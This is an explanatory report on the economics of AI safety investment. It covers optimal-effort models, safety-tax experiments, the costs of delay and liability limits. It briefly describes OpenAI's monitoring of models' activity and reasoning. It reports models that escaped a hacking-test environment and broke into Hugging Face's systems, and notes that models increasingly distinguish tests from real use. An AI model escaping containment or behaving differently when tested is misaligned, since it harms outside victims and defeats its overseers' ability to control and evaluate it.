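# Why AI developers may under-invest in safety: costs, incentives and evidence

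## Safety effort and the level that would be enough

A company building very capable AI systems under-invests in safety when it puts less into making them safe than would be best if harm to everyone counted. Its safety effort is the money, computing power ("compute"), staff time and delay that lower the chance or size of harm. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have argued for years that companies have reasons to under-invest, much as factories have reasons to pollute. It is harder to show that they do, because that requires one figure for what a company does and another for what it ought to do, and people disagree about both.

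### Frontier developers and their safety work

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The number of training operations is an imperfect measure of capability because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the training count doesn't include that computation.

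The safety work of these companies falls into six main kinds.

- Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Part of it is interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's outputs from its inner workings, which Bengio and colleagues describe as still unreliable.
- Testing for dangerous capabilities shows whether a model could, say, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Developers use standard tests and also "red-teaming", in which people or programs play the attacker and hunt for weaknesses.
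- Safeguards against misuse make it harder to get harmful help out of a model. Developers train models to refuse, filter requests and answers, and vet users before giving them the riskier functions.
- Monitoring happens after release. Developers watch how people use a system, close the accounts of criminals and record incidents.
- Security keeps thieves away from a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Someone who holds the weights can run the model where its developer cannot watch.
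- Delay means holding a model back, or giving it to a few users first, until the tests and safeguards are ready.

Much of this already appears in company policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared documents from twelve companies and found that they share thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, and measures that limit how people can use a released model.

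Delay is easy to overlook because it barely shows in a budget. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months may pay its safety staff nothing extra and still give up a great deal of revenue. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then researchers at OpenAI, count the willingness to delay a release or abandon a project that fails a high bar of safety as part of responsible development. Measuring safety effort only by salaries and compute leaves out both delayed releases and abandoned projects.

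A developer's effort is only part of what a society does about AI risk. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the 2026 international report sorts protective measures into four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and "societal resilience", which is the capacity of the rest of society to withstand the harm. The last layer is mostly outside a developer's control.

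### Spending little, cutting, and spending too little

Critics of AI companies often conflate three complaints. One is that safety gets a small share of the budget. This compares safety spending with the company's other spending, but doesn't show how much safety the company's models need. A firm whose models could hardly hurt anyone might be right to spend almost nothing on safety.

Another complaint is that a company has cut its safety effort since last year, but a cut doesn't show that the effort is now too low, because the earlier level may have been more than enough. A company can also raise its effort every year and still fall further behind what is needed, if the danger from its models grows faster than its effort.

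A company under-invests in safety when it does less than would be best once everyone's losses are counted. Showing this requires some way of working out the best level. Evidence that a company devotes a small share of its resources to safety, or has cut its safety effort, may bear on the question but cannot prove under-investment on its own.

### A basic model

The simplest way to work out the best level treats safety effort as a purchase that lowers the odds of a disaster. Let s be the effort in dollars and p(s) the chance of disaster at that effort. Assume that

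p(s) = p0 · exp(−ks)

where p0 is the chance with no effort at all and k measures how well effort works. On this curve each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If $100 million halves the risk, the next $100 million halves it again. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same curve for the spending of a whole society, with one refinement: some of the risk stays however much anyone spends.

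Now let L be the loss if the disaster happens. The developer wants to make the sum of its effort and its expected loss as small as possible:

s + p(s) · L

It should go on adding effort as long as the next dollar takes more than a dollar off the expected loss. The next dollar takes off k · p0 · exp(−ks) · L. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for s gives

s* = (1/k) · ln(k · p0 · L)

If k · p0 · L is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the best effort is zero.

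The value of s* depends on which loss is used for L. The private loss is the part of the harm that the developer would bear, and the social loss is all of the harm. The private loss is normally smaller, since most of the people a disaster would hurt are outside the company. A developer under-invests when its effort is below the s* calculated from the social loss.

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 1% with no safety effort, and that each $100 million spent on safety halves it. Suppose also that a disaster would cost the developer $1 trillion and the world as a whole $100 trillion.

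| Loss that counts | Best effort | Chance of disaster that remains | Expected social loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, $1 trillion | about $611 million | about 1 in 6,900 | about $14.4 billion |
| Social, $100 trillion | about $1,276 million | about 1 in 690,000 | about $144 million |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p0 or k for a real model, and $611 million is not an estimate of what any company should spend. The example is useful because it shows how the answers change with the inputs.

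The gap between the two efforts is (1/k) · ln(social loss / private loss), or about $664 million. Society has a hundred times as much to lose as the developer, so it wants the remaining risk to be a hundred times smaller, which takes about 6.64 more halvings at $100 million each. The gap does not depend on the starting risk, p0. If p0 were 2% instead of 1%, the developer and society would each want one more halving, so both figures would rise by $100 million and the gap would stay the same. Two people who disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree on the size of the shortfall, provided they agree on k and on the ratio of the losses.

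Although a hundredfold difference in what is at stake produces only about a twofold difference in effort, spending the missing $664 million would have removed some $14.3 billion of expected harm. The gap in spending also widens when safety work is less effective. If halving the risk cost $1 billion, the gap would be about $6.6 billion. The formula for the gap holds only while the developer has reason to spend something. With the original figures, a developer whose private loss was below about $14.4 billion would do best for itself by spending nothing, and the shortfall would be the full $1,276 million.

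The same example shows how the three complaints differ. A developer that doubled its effort from $300 million to $600 million would still be under-investing, while one that cut its effort from $1,500 million to $1,300 million would not.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the shape of the curve, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies smaller failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. It models the cost of accidents as falling with a power of the amount of safety training data, a pattern that machine-learning researchers have found for other kinds of error. At high levels of effort, the return on a further dollar shrinks more slowly on such a curve than on the exponential one, so a larger loss justifies much more extra effort. If disaster risk fell in inverse proportion to effort, the best effort would grow roughly with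 the square root of the loss. Society would still want more effort than the developer would choose, but about ten times as much instead of twice, and the gap would depend on p0 after all.

### Why the benchmark is in dispute

Using the model to judge whether safety spending is too low requires numerical estimates, and in the best-known attempt the result depends heavily on them. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade, half of which spending could remove, and gives optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP a year. He then ran 10 million simulations over ranges of values for the uncertain quantities, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP with no weight on future generations.

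In 33% of those runs, though, the best amount to spend was zero. In these runs, the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it, so, as in the basic model, the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. If the baseline risk is cut from 1% to 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the optimum falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. A sceptic about AI risk can therefore accept Jones's reasoning but reject his conclusion.

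Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" on safety. Stanford GSB put his minimum at 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. This national target does not determine how much any one developer should spend. Jones also writes that the labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning harms and benefits to other people. This is plausible, but his model cannot show it because it contains one representative person and no labs.

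A further difficulty is that other people share in the benefits of AI as well as the harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a single company deciding when to release a technology that may prove unsafe. The company bears only part of any harm, as liability, and receives only part of any benefit, as profit. It chooses the release time that is best for society exactly when the ratio of the harm to others to its own liability equals the ratio of the benefit to consumers to its own profit. In the worked example, the harm to others is 99 times the developer's own loss, so consumers would have to gain 99 times the developer's profit for the two effects to cancel. Most products seem unlikely to provide that much benefit, though one that cured many diseases perhaps could. The benefit to consumers matters most when the company is considering a delay, because users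 who have to wait lose out as well as the company.

Other writers use other standards, and the same spending can be too much by one and too little by another. Askell and colleagues call a system responsibly developed if its risks are at levels that most people would consider tolerable, given good enough evidence. A developer could meet this limit on risk and still leave cheap improvements undone. The preamble to California's law refers to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" but gives no figure. Tsoy measures investment against industry profit and market welfare. Competing firms that build products on someone else's model tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the company that supplies the model may invest less.

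In practice, developers choose their own safety standard. Bengio and colleagues report that when a developer decides a risk is acceptable, there is no established mechanism for checking that decision before release.

### Six explanations

The basic model contains only two of the several possible reasons developers might under-invest in safety. The first is that safety costs money, which the model counts as s, though it can also reduce speed and performance. The second is that much of the harm would fall on others, which the model represents as the difference between the private and the social loss. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure, though they say only that market dynamics "may" produce it.

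The other four come from what the model leaves out. It has no term for gains, but a developer that expects an enormous profit or benefit to the world might knowingly accept a high risk to get it.

A company that fears finishing behind a rival gives up time as well as money when it works on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find conditions under which firms race toward human-level AI even though reaching it has negative expected value. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that a firm's concern for its own survival further reduces the care it takes to prevent the rarest and largest disasters.

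The model also assumes that the developer knows p0 and k. Real developers have to guess at both, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Ignorance could lead a company to spend too much on safety as well as too little, so it explains under-investment only if there is some further reason why companies would tend to spend too little.

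Finally, the model has a single decision-maker who cares only about the company's losses. A real company has many teams, and safety effort can fall when each assumes that another is handling the problem. It also has employees who care whether their work hurts people, which can raise safety effort. Askell and colleagues assume a purely profit-seeking firm in much of their analysis, but they call this a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible.

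The explanations predict different things. If the main cause is harm to others, a developer with no competitors would still invest too little in safety. If it is competition, the shortfall should shrink when rivals fall behind or agree on common rules. If it is ignorance, better measurement should change developers' behaviour even if their incentives stay the same. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. The models of Tsoy and of Choi and colleagues have since made the theory more exact, but identifying which of these causes is at work requires evidence about actual companies.

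## What safety costs a developer and what it earns back

The basic model treats safety effort as a single sum of money, but safety work also takes staff time and computing power, and it can weaken models, cause delays and drive customers away. Developers recover some of these losses because safety work can also win customers and prevent expensive accidents. A company has its own reasons to do safety work that benefits it overall, so any shortfall should be largest where the work is a heavy burden and brings the company little benefit.

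### Staff and compute

A safety researcher costs a developer a salary and also the revenue that person could have brought in by improving a product. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. (An S-1 is the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public.) Moving one engineer from a product to safety would cost far less than $6.6 million, because most of that revenue comes from models that already exist. But the lost revenue has probably grown as revenue per employee has risen. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, which should make both safety and product engineering cheaper.

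The most useful public figure for compute comes from OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which puts the overhead of a new monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computation a model performs when it runs, including when it attempts tasks during training. The 20% is a share of the monitored inference only, not of OpenAI's total compute.

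For all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the system covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and testing in which the model uses tools such as a code interpreter. It also covers any tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released and thought might have critical hacking ability. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word-sized piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. They read the reasoning because it can reveal misbehaviour far better than actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another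 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The 20% applies only to monitored inference, so the increase in a developer's total compute depends on how much of that total goes to monitored inference. If a tenth does, monitoring adds 2% to the total, and if half does, it adds 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose the fraction. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). A company with that bill that spent a tenth of it on monitored inference would pay about $180 million per half-year for monitoring at OpenAI's rate.

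Besides the monitoring, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another, which it says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures for the cost or the delays. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs still had to be moved to the stricter systems.

### Lost performance

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other things. Researchers call the loss a safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition for reasoning. Let J₀ be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J₁ its performance afterwards. Then

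safety tax = J₀ − J₁ if J₁ is lower than J₀, and zero otherwise

This leaves open whether a tax exists in any given case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax more strongly, as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. The experiments support the weaker claim better, because the size of the loss varies greatly with the method.

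The clearest measurements come from *Safety Tax* (2025). Huang, Hu and colleagues took three open models that other groups had trained to reason at length before answering, and trained each further on 1,000 safety examples of one of two types. DirectRefusal examples pair a harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require doctoral-level knowledge, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful questions drew a harmful answer.

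| Model | Measure | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | GPQA accuracy | 58.59% | 51.52% | 35.35% |
| | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | GPQA accuracy | 55.56% | 54.55% | 40.40% |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMO32B | GPQA accuracy | 49.49% | 41.41% | 34.85% |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

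DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers also tested s1.1-32B on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME24 and MATH500. With DirectRefusal, its average over all three benchmarks fell from 63.40% to 32.49%, below the 40.76% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain halved the same model's harmful answers and lowered its average by 7.09 points. For LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by eight points without making the model safer.

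In one example from the paper, s1.1-32B was asked for the f-word in Spanish, a question labelled harmful in the test data. Before safety training, the model worked out the right answer. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but got it wrong. The example also shows how broadly the test defines harm, since a language student might ask the same thing.

DeepSeek32B lost only about one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspected the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests that idea by rewriting safety examples in the style of the model that will train on them. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the DirectRefusal dataset and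 21.2% for R1-ACT, without reducing safety. Models lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from their own style. *SAVeR²* tries another remedy, choosing examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for answers that a program can check.

At least part of the safety tax, then, comes from crude methods, and research can reduce it. Training with DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and with SafeChain about fifteen, so nearly all of the tax was lost ability. However, the models were small and the procedure was deliberately simplified, so the point losses are weak evidence of what a frontier developer gives up.

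Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, makes a broader version of the claim. Its overview says that recent research has found "gains in safety reducing accuracy". The studies it describes support this less strongly than the wording suggests. In one, Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on pictures of faces. Adding noise to protect privacy cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points, while training on more varied images to make the classifiers robust improved it. In another, on medical and financial data, privacy protection cut accuracy at recognising Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 points. A third compared 11 language models and found that the one best at avoiding toxic output, Llama 2 7B, was not the most accurate. Since those models differed in many other ways, the comparison can't show how much accuracy, if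 any, they lost through safety training. Stanford HAI notes that the studies concern specific tasks and not general-purpose systems.

### Customers who object

Some safeguards lose sales even when they work well. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to spot new kinds of cyberattack. Many business customers expect an AI company to keep none of this data. Rachel Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that Anthropic had foreseen the problem, writing that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

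Competitors did not adopt Anthropic's data retention rule. OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August, and less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on a replacement for the rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The replacement took hundreds of hours of work with customers, and Anthropic does not charge for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

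Under the new arrangement, customers still keep the data for 30 days, but on their own cloud systems and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack. This keeps much of the safeguard, but Anthropic has given up access to the records, so only the customer can look at them and decide what to do. The arrangement probably works well when an outsider has stolen a customer's account, but seems weaker when the customer, or someone senior there, is the attacker.

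Large customers have a lot of leverage in such disputes. The Greek business site newmoney reported in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* that five of them accounted for 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Developers also turn some buyers away. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but only customers in Anthropic's trusted-access programmes can buy Mythos, which is set up for security and life-science work. Anthropic loses a sale when a buyer needs Mythos but doesn't qualify, though it loses fewer sales by offering two versions than it would by withholding the model altogether.

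### The price of a delay

A delay has two costs. The company loses the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in, and it may lose its lead over rivals:

cost of delay = (weeks × weekly revenue × share of revenue the new model would add) + (added chance of losing the lead × value of the lead)

Anthropic's revenue provides realistic numbers for the first part. The company told prospective investors that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. That is about $1.29 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 20%, a six-week delay would defer 6 × $1.29 billion × 0.20, or about $1.55 billion. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic later filed a revenue figure of $16.95 billion with the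 regulator. Using that figure raises the deferred revenue only to $1.56 billion.

The 20% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. At 5% the delay costs about $390 million, and at 40% about $3.1 billion. Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that model quality matters a good deal. Its revenue rose by around 45% from the second quarter to the third, after rising more than 140% the quarter before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, attributes the slowdown to the data-retention rule and a period in which Anthropic's models compared less well with those of rivals. But customers were also finding new uses for AI throughout, so the figures don't show how much any one model added.

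Some of the $1.55 billion would be delayed rather than lost. If a bank signs its contract six weeks late, the developer loses only six weeks' interest on the payment. Even if the whole $1.55 billion were delayed, the lost interest would be about $18 million at 10% a year. But a programmer who spends those weeks using an older model, or a rival's, won't do the same work again afterwards, so that revenue is lost. At the 85% gross margin that Anthropic gave investors, losing the full $1.55 billion in revenue would reduce its gross profit by about $1.3 billion.

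A lead over competitors is much harder to value. Some investors thought a fair price for Anthropic was $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. If being ahead accounts for $100 billion of this, about a twentieth, then a delay that raises the chance of losing the lead by two percentage points has an expected cost of $2 billion, more than the deferred revenue. A manager unsure of the $100 billion or the two points could easily reach a figure ten times larger or smaller.

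The evidence on the value of a lead is mixed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, estimates that an advantage on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers persists. A developer whose customers have built its product into their daily work can therefore tolerate some delay. But for the same reason, customers who choose a rival during the delay may never come back, and they would have become more valuable with time. As of September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. Managers who believe this will be very reluctant to lose time. Even so, Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

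### What safety work earns

Preventing accidents is the most obvious return. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if dangerous abilities are discovered after release. With the same assumed 20%, having a model off the market for a 13-week quarter would cost about $3.36 billion in revenue. Because such a withdrawal is only a possibility, a certain six-week delay would recover its lost revenue only if it cut the chance of a withdrawal by at least 6/13, or about 46 percentage points.

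If the accident also drove away customers worth 5% of revenue for a year, the loss would double to about $6.7 billion. To break even, the delay would then need to cut the chance of the accident by 23 percentage points, which few delays can be relied on to do. Monitoring at $180 million per half-year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of the same accident by a little over five points. On these numbers, a profit-seeking developer would readily pay for monitoring but would rarely find a long delay worthwhile.

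Safety work can also help with hiring. According to newmoney, Anthropic presents its commitment to its mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented people. Anthropic makes this claim about itself in a document meant to sell shares and gives no measurement of the effect. The claim is still plausible, given how much revenue each employee supports.

There is less direct evidence that customers pay more for a safer model. Businesses do seem to care more about safety than they did. Stanford HAI found that the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. But 48% named budget constraints as an obstacle to implementing such policies, which suggests that many would be reluctant to pay much extra.

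### Did the Hugging Face incident change the incentives?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Some people concerned with AI safety have since argued that the incident gave AI companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety.

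On this argument, additional safety effort stops being profitable beyond a certain level, and that level rises as models become more capable, because they can cause more expensive accidents. A company that doesn't keep up gradually falls below the level without noticing, until an accident exposes the gap and the company catches up. The basic model also implies that the level rises, because a developer wants to spend more on safety when it raises its estimate of the risk or of its own loss.

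The argument implies that a charity mostly saves companies money when it funds safety research they would soon find profitable to do themselves. If the research only prevents small, visible accidents, it may also postpone the alarm that would have made companies and governments act.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument quite well. Before the incident, it mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Within weeks it had widened the monitoring and accepted the 20% overhead. But OpenAI attributed the changes to both the incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and that evidence alone might have prompted much of the same work. We also don't know that the motive was commercial, since fear of regulation or of hurting people would have led to the same announcement. According to The Next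 Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the overhead came from internal research and that customers would not be charged for it.

Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it had no need to pause as long as its existing safeguards held. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

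Investors did not clearly punish the industry for hacking incidents by AI agents. Business Standard reported in October that a series of these incidents had raised concern about Anthropic's share sale. In November the company completed the largest initial public offering in history, and a few days later its shares stood 4.7% above the offer price. The shares might have sold for more without the incidents, but buyers were clearly willing to accept the risk.

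The data-retention dispute is harder to reconcile with a general shift toward safety. OpenAI announced its zero-retention option the month after the break-in, and Anthropic began to soften its data-retention rule soon afterwards. In the same few months, one company spent more on controlling its own models while competition weakened another's safeguard against misuse by customers. The incident may well have strengthened the commercial case for preventing accidents that would make headlines, but it does not seem to have strengthened the case for safeguards that customers dislike.

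### The kinds of safety that customers pay for

Customers have most reason to pay for safety when a failure would hurt them and they can tell safer products from less safe ones. Reliability meets both conditions. In one accuracy test that Stanford HAI describes, the rate of made-up answers ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models, and a law firm would soon notice that difference. Tsoy finds that competing firms can invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profit, a result that applies to small failures of this kind.

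Customers also want their data kept secure, and the retention dispute shows how hard they will push for this. More than 100 customers, including banks and law firms, helped Anthropic develop its new system, Metz reports. OpenAI is testing a method that would hide customers' prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its computers process them. This security can make other kinds of safety harder to provide, because a developer that can't see what its customers are doing will have more trouble catching the few who are planning an attack.

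Safety measures that protect people other than the customer are hard to sell. When Anthropic kept records to detect cyberattacks, its customers gave up privacy, but much of the benefit went to people the attackers might have targeted. Any one customer who accepted the record-keeping would have made those people only slightly safer.

Rare catastrophes have this problem too, and customers also can't see how well a developer guards against them. In ordinary office use, a model with excellent protection against helping to build a biological weapon looks the same as one with poor protection. Published scores don't help customers much in telling them apart. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a standard set of tests. On AILuminate, another benchmark, most models earn a "good" or "very good" rating in normal use, and nearly all of them do worse when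 someone deliberately tries to get past their safeguards. Developers' average score on a transparency index also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Customers are unlikely to pay for this protection, so the commercial case for it rests mostly on the owners' wish to keep their company. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that wipes out a company worth $1.8 trillion, and a six-week delay would halve that chance. The delay is then worth $900 million to the owners, less than the $1.3 billion of gross profit it might cost them. If the chance were 1 in 100, the delay would be worth $9 billion, and the owners should want it even if no customer noticed.

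## Harm that falls on other people

The owners of an AI company can't lose more than the company is worth, however much damage a disaster does. Other people bear any further loss, which makes it an externality. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that if companies don't pay for the danger to outsiders, they will take too many risks with AI systems that are hard to predict or control.

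Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, is meant to make developers pay for the harm they cause. If it worked perfectly, a developer's private loss would equal the social loss, and in the basic model the developer would choose the level of safety effort that is best for society. In practice, a developer can avoid paying for much of the harm.

### Victims outside the company

A customer can negotiate compensation terms before buying a product, or cancel the contract if the product causes harm. But a hospital that never bought anything from an AI developer may still lose its records to an attacker who used the developer's model. The hospital has no contract to cancel, so unless a regulator steps in, its main way to put pressure on the developer is to sue.

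An AI accident can also harm the developer's rivals. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, says Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Suppose an accident costs the responsible developer $10 billion in business and each of four rivals $5 billion. The developer has reason to count only its own $10 billion, a third of the industry's loss, and none of the harm to the public.

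### A company can lose only what it has

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they can't pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability exactly like one that would bring $30,000, because he loses everything either way. If H is the harm and A is the injurer's assets, the injurer minimises

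s + p(s) · (H or A, whichever is smaller)

When an injurer's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, it takes care as if the harm were only as large as its assets. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build a plant it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

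In the basic example, each time the private loss halves, the developer's best level of safety spending falls by $100 million, which is what it costs to halve the risk. The table adds two real figures for what a developer might lose. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion.

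| What the developer can lose | Its best effort | Chance of disaster that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1.75 trillion (Anthropic's market value) | about $692 million | about 1 in 12,100 |
| $1 trillion (the basic example) | about $611 million | about 1 in 6,900 |
| $500 billion | about $511 million | about 1 in 3,500 |
| $250 billion | about $411 million | about 1 in 1,700 |
| $131.8 billion (Anthropic's cash and short-term investments) | about $319 million | about 1 in 910 |
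| $14.4 billion or less | zero | 1 in 100 |

The risk figures are invented, but the table shows why a small developer could be more dangerous than a large one. A start-up worth $10 billion with an equally risky model would itself be best off spending nothing on safety.

Market value is a better measure of the owners' incentives, since a ruinous court judgment would take the whole company from them. Victims could probably collect much less, because most of the $1.75 trillion comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and a disaster could quickly erase those expectations. The cash must also cover other obligations. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A developer could therefore have strong reasons to avoid a disaster and still be unable to compensate many of the people it hurt.

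Shavell's point about whether to build the plant at all also applies to releasing an AI model. In the basic example, a developer with $1 trillion to lose spends $611 million on safety and still faces an expected loss of about $144 million, for a total of $756 million. It would therefore expect to profit from releasing a model that earns $5 billion. But with that much spent on safety, society's total cost, including expected harm, is about $15 billion, so releasing the model is a mistake unless other people gain at least $10 billion from it. If the developer spent the amount on safety that is best for society, the total cost would be about $1.4 billion, and the same model would be well worth releasing.

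Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is milder under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because a company that takes the care the law requires escapes liability entirely. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

In the basic example, this helps only a little. If the whole $1 trillion is liability, a developer that ignores the legal standard faces a total cost of $756 million, so it would meet any standard that costs less. The best level of effort for society costs $1,276 million. A court that demanded this much would get no extra effort, because the developer would find it cheaper to be negligent and risk the company. The developer would need to have about $37 trillion at stake before full compliance paid off.

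### Harm that is hard to trace

A company that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may still avoid paying if nobody can prove what it did. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the injurer who can't pay from the "disappearing defendant" whom victims never catch. If victims have only a one-in-four chance of proving their case, the developer's expected payment falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. In the basic example, that reduces the amount the developer is best off spending on safety from $611 million to $411 million.

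When only some victims win in court, courts can restore a company's incentive to prevent harm by multiplying the damages it pays. If one victim in four wins, the company would pay each winner four times the damage. Weil notes that courts typically use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when most of a defendant's victims are unlikely to win a lawsuit. But raising damages above the company's total assets adds no further incentive.

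Weil expects that victims could trace many AI harms to a specific system and company, unlike the damage from greenhouse gases. This seems right when an AI agent acts on its own, as with the models that broke into Hugging Face, whose developer is publicly known. The argument is less convincing when a person commits the crime with a model's help. EconoFact, a site that explains economic research, notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI played any part in a cyberattack. Even with proof, a developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. Anthropic's new data-retention arrangement might make the evidence harder to get, because the records stay with the customer.

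### The insurance gap

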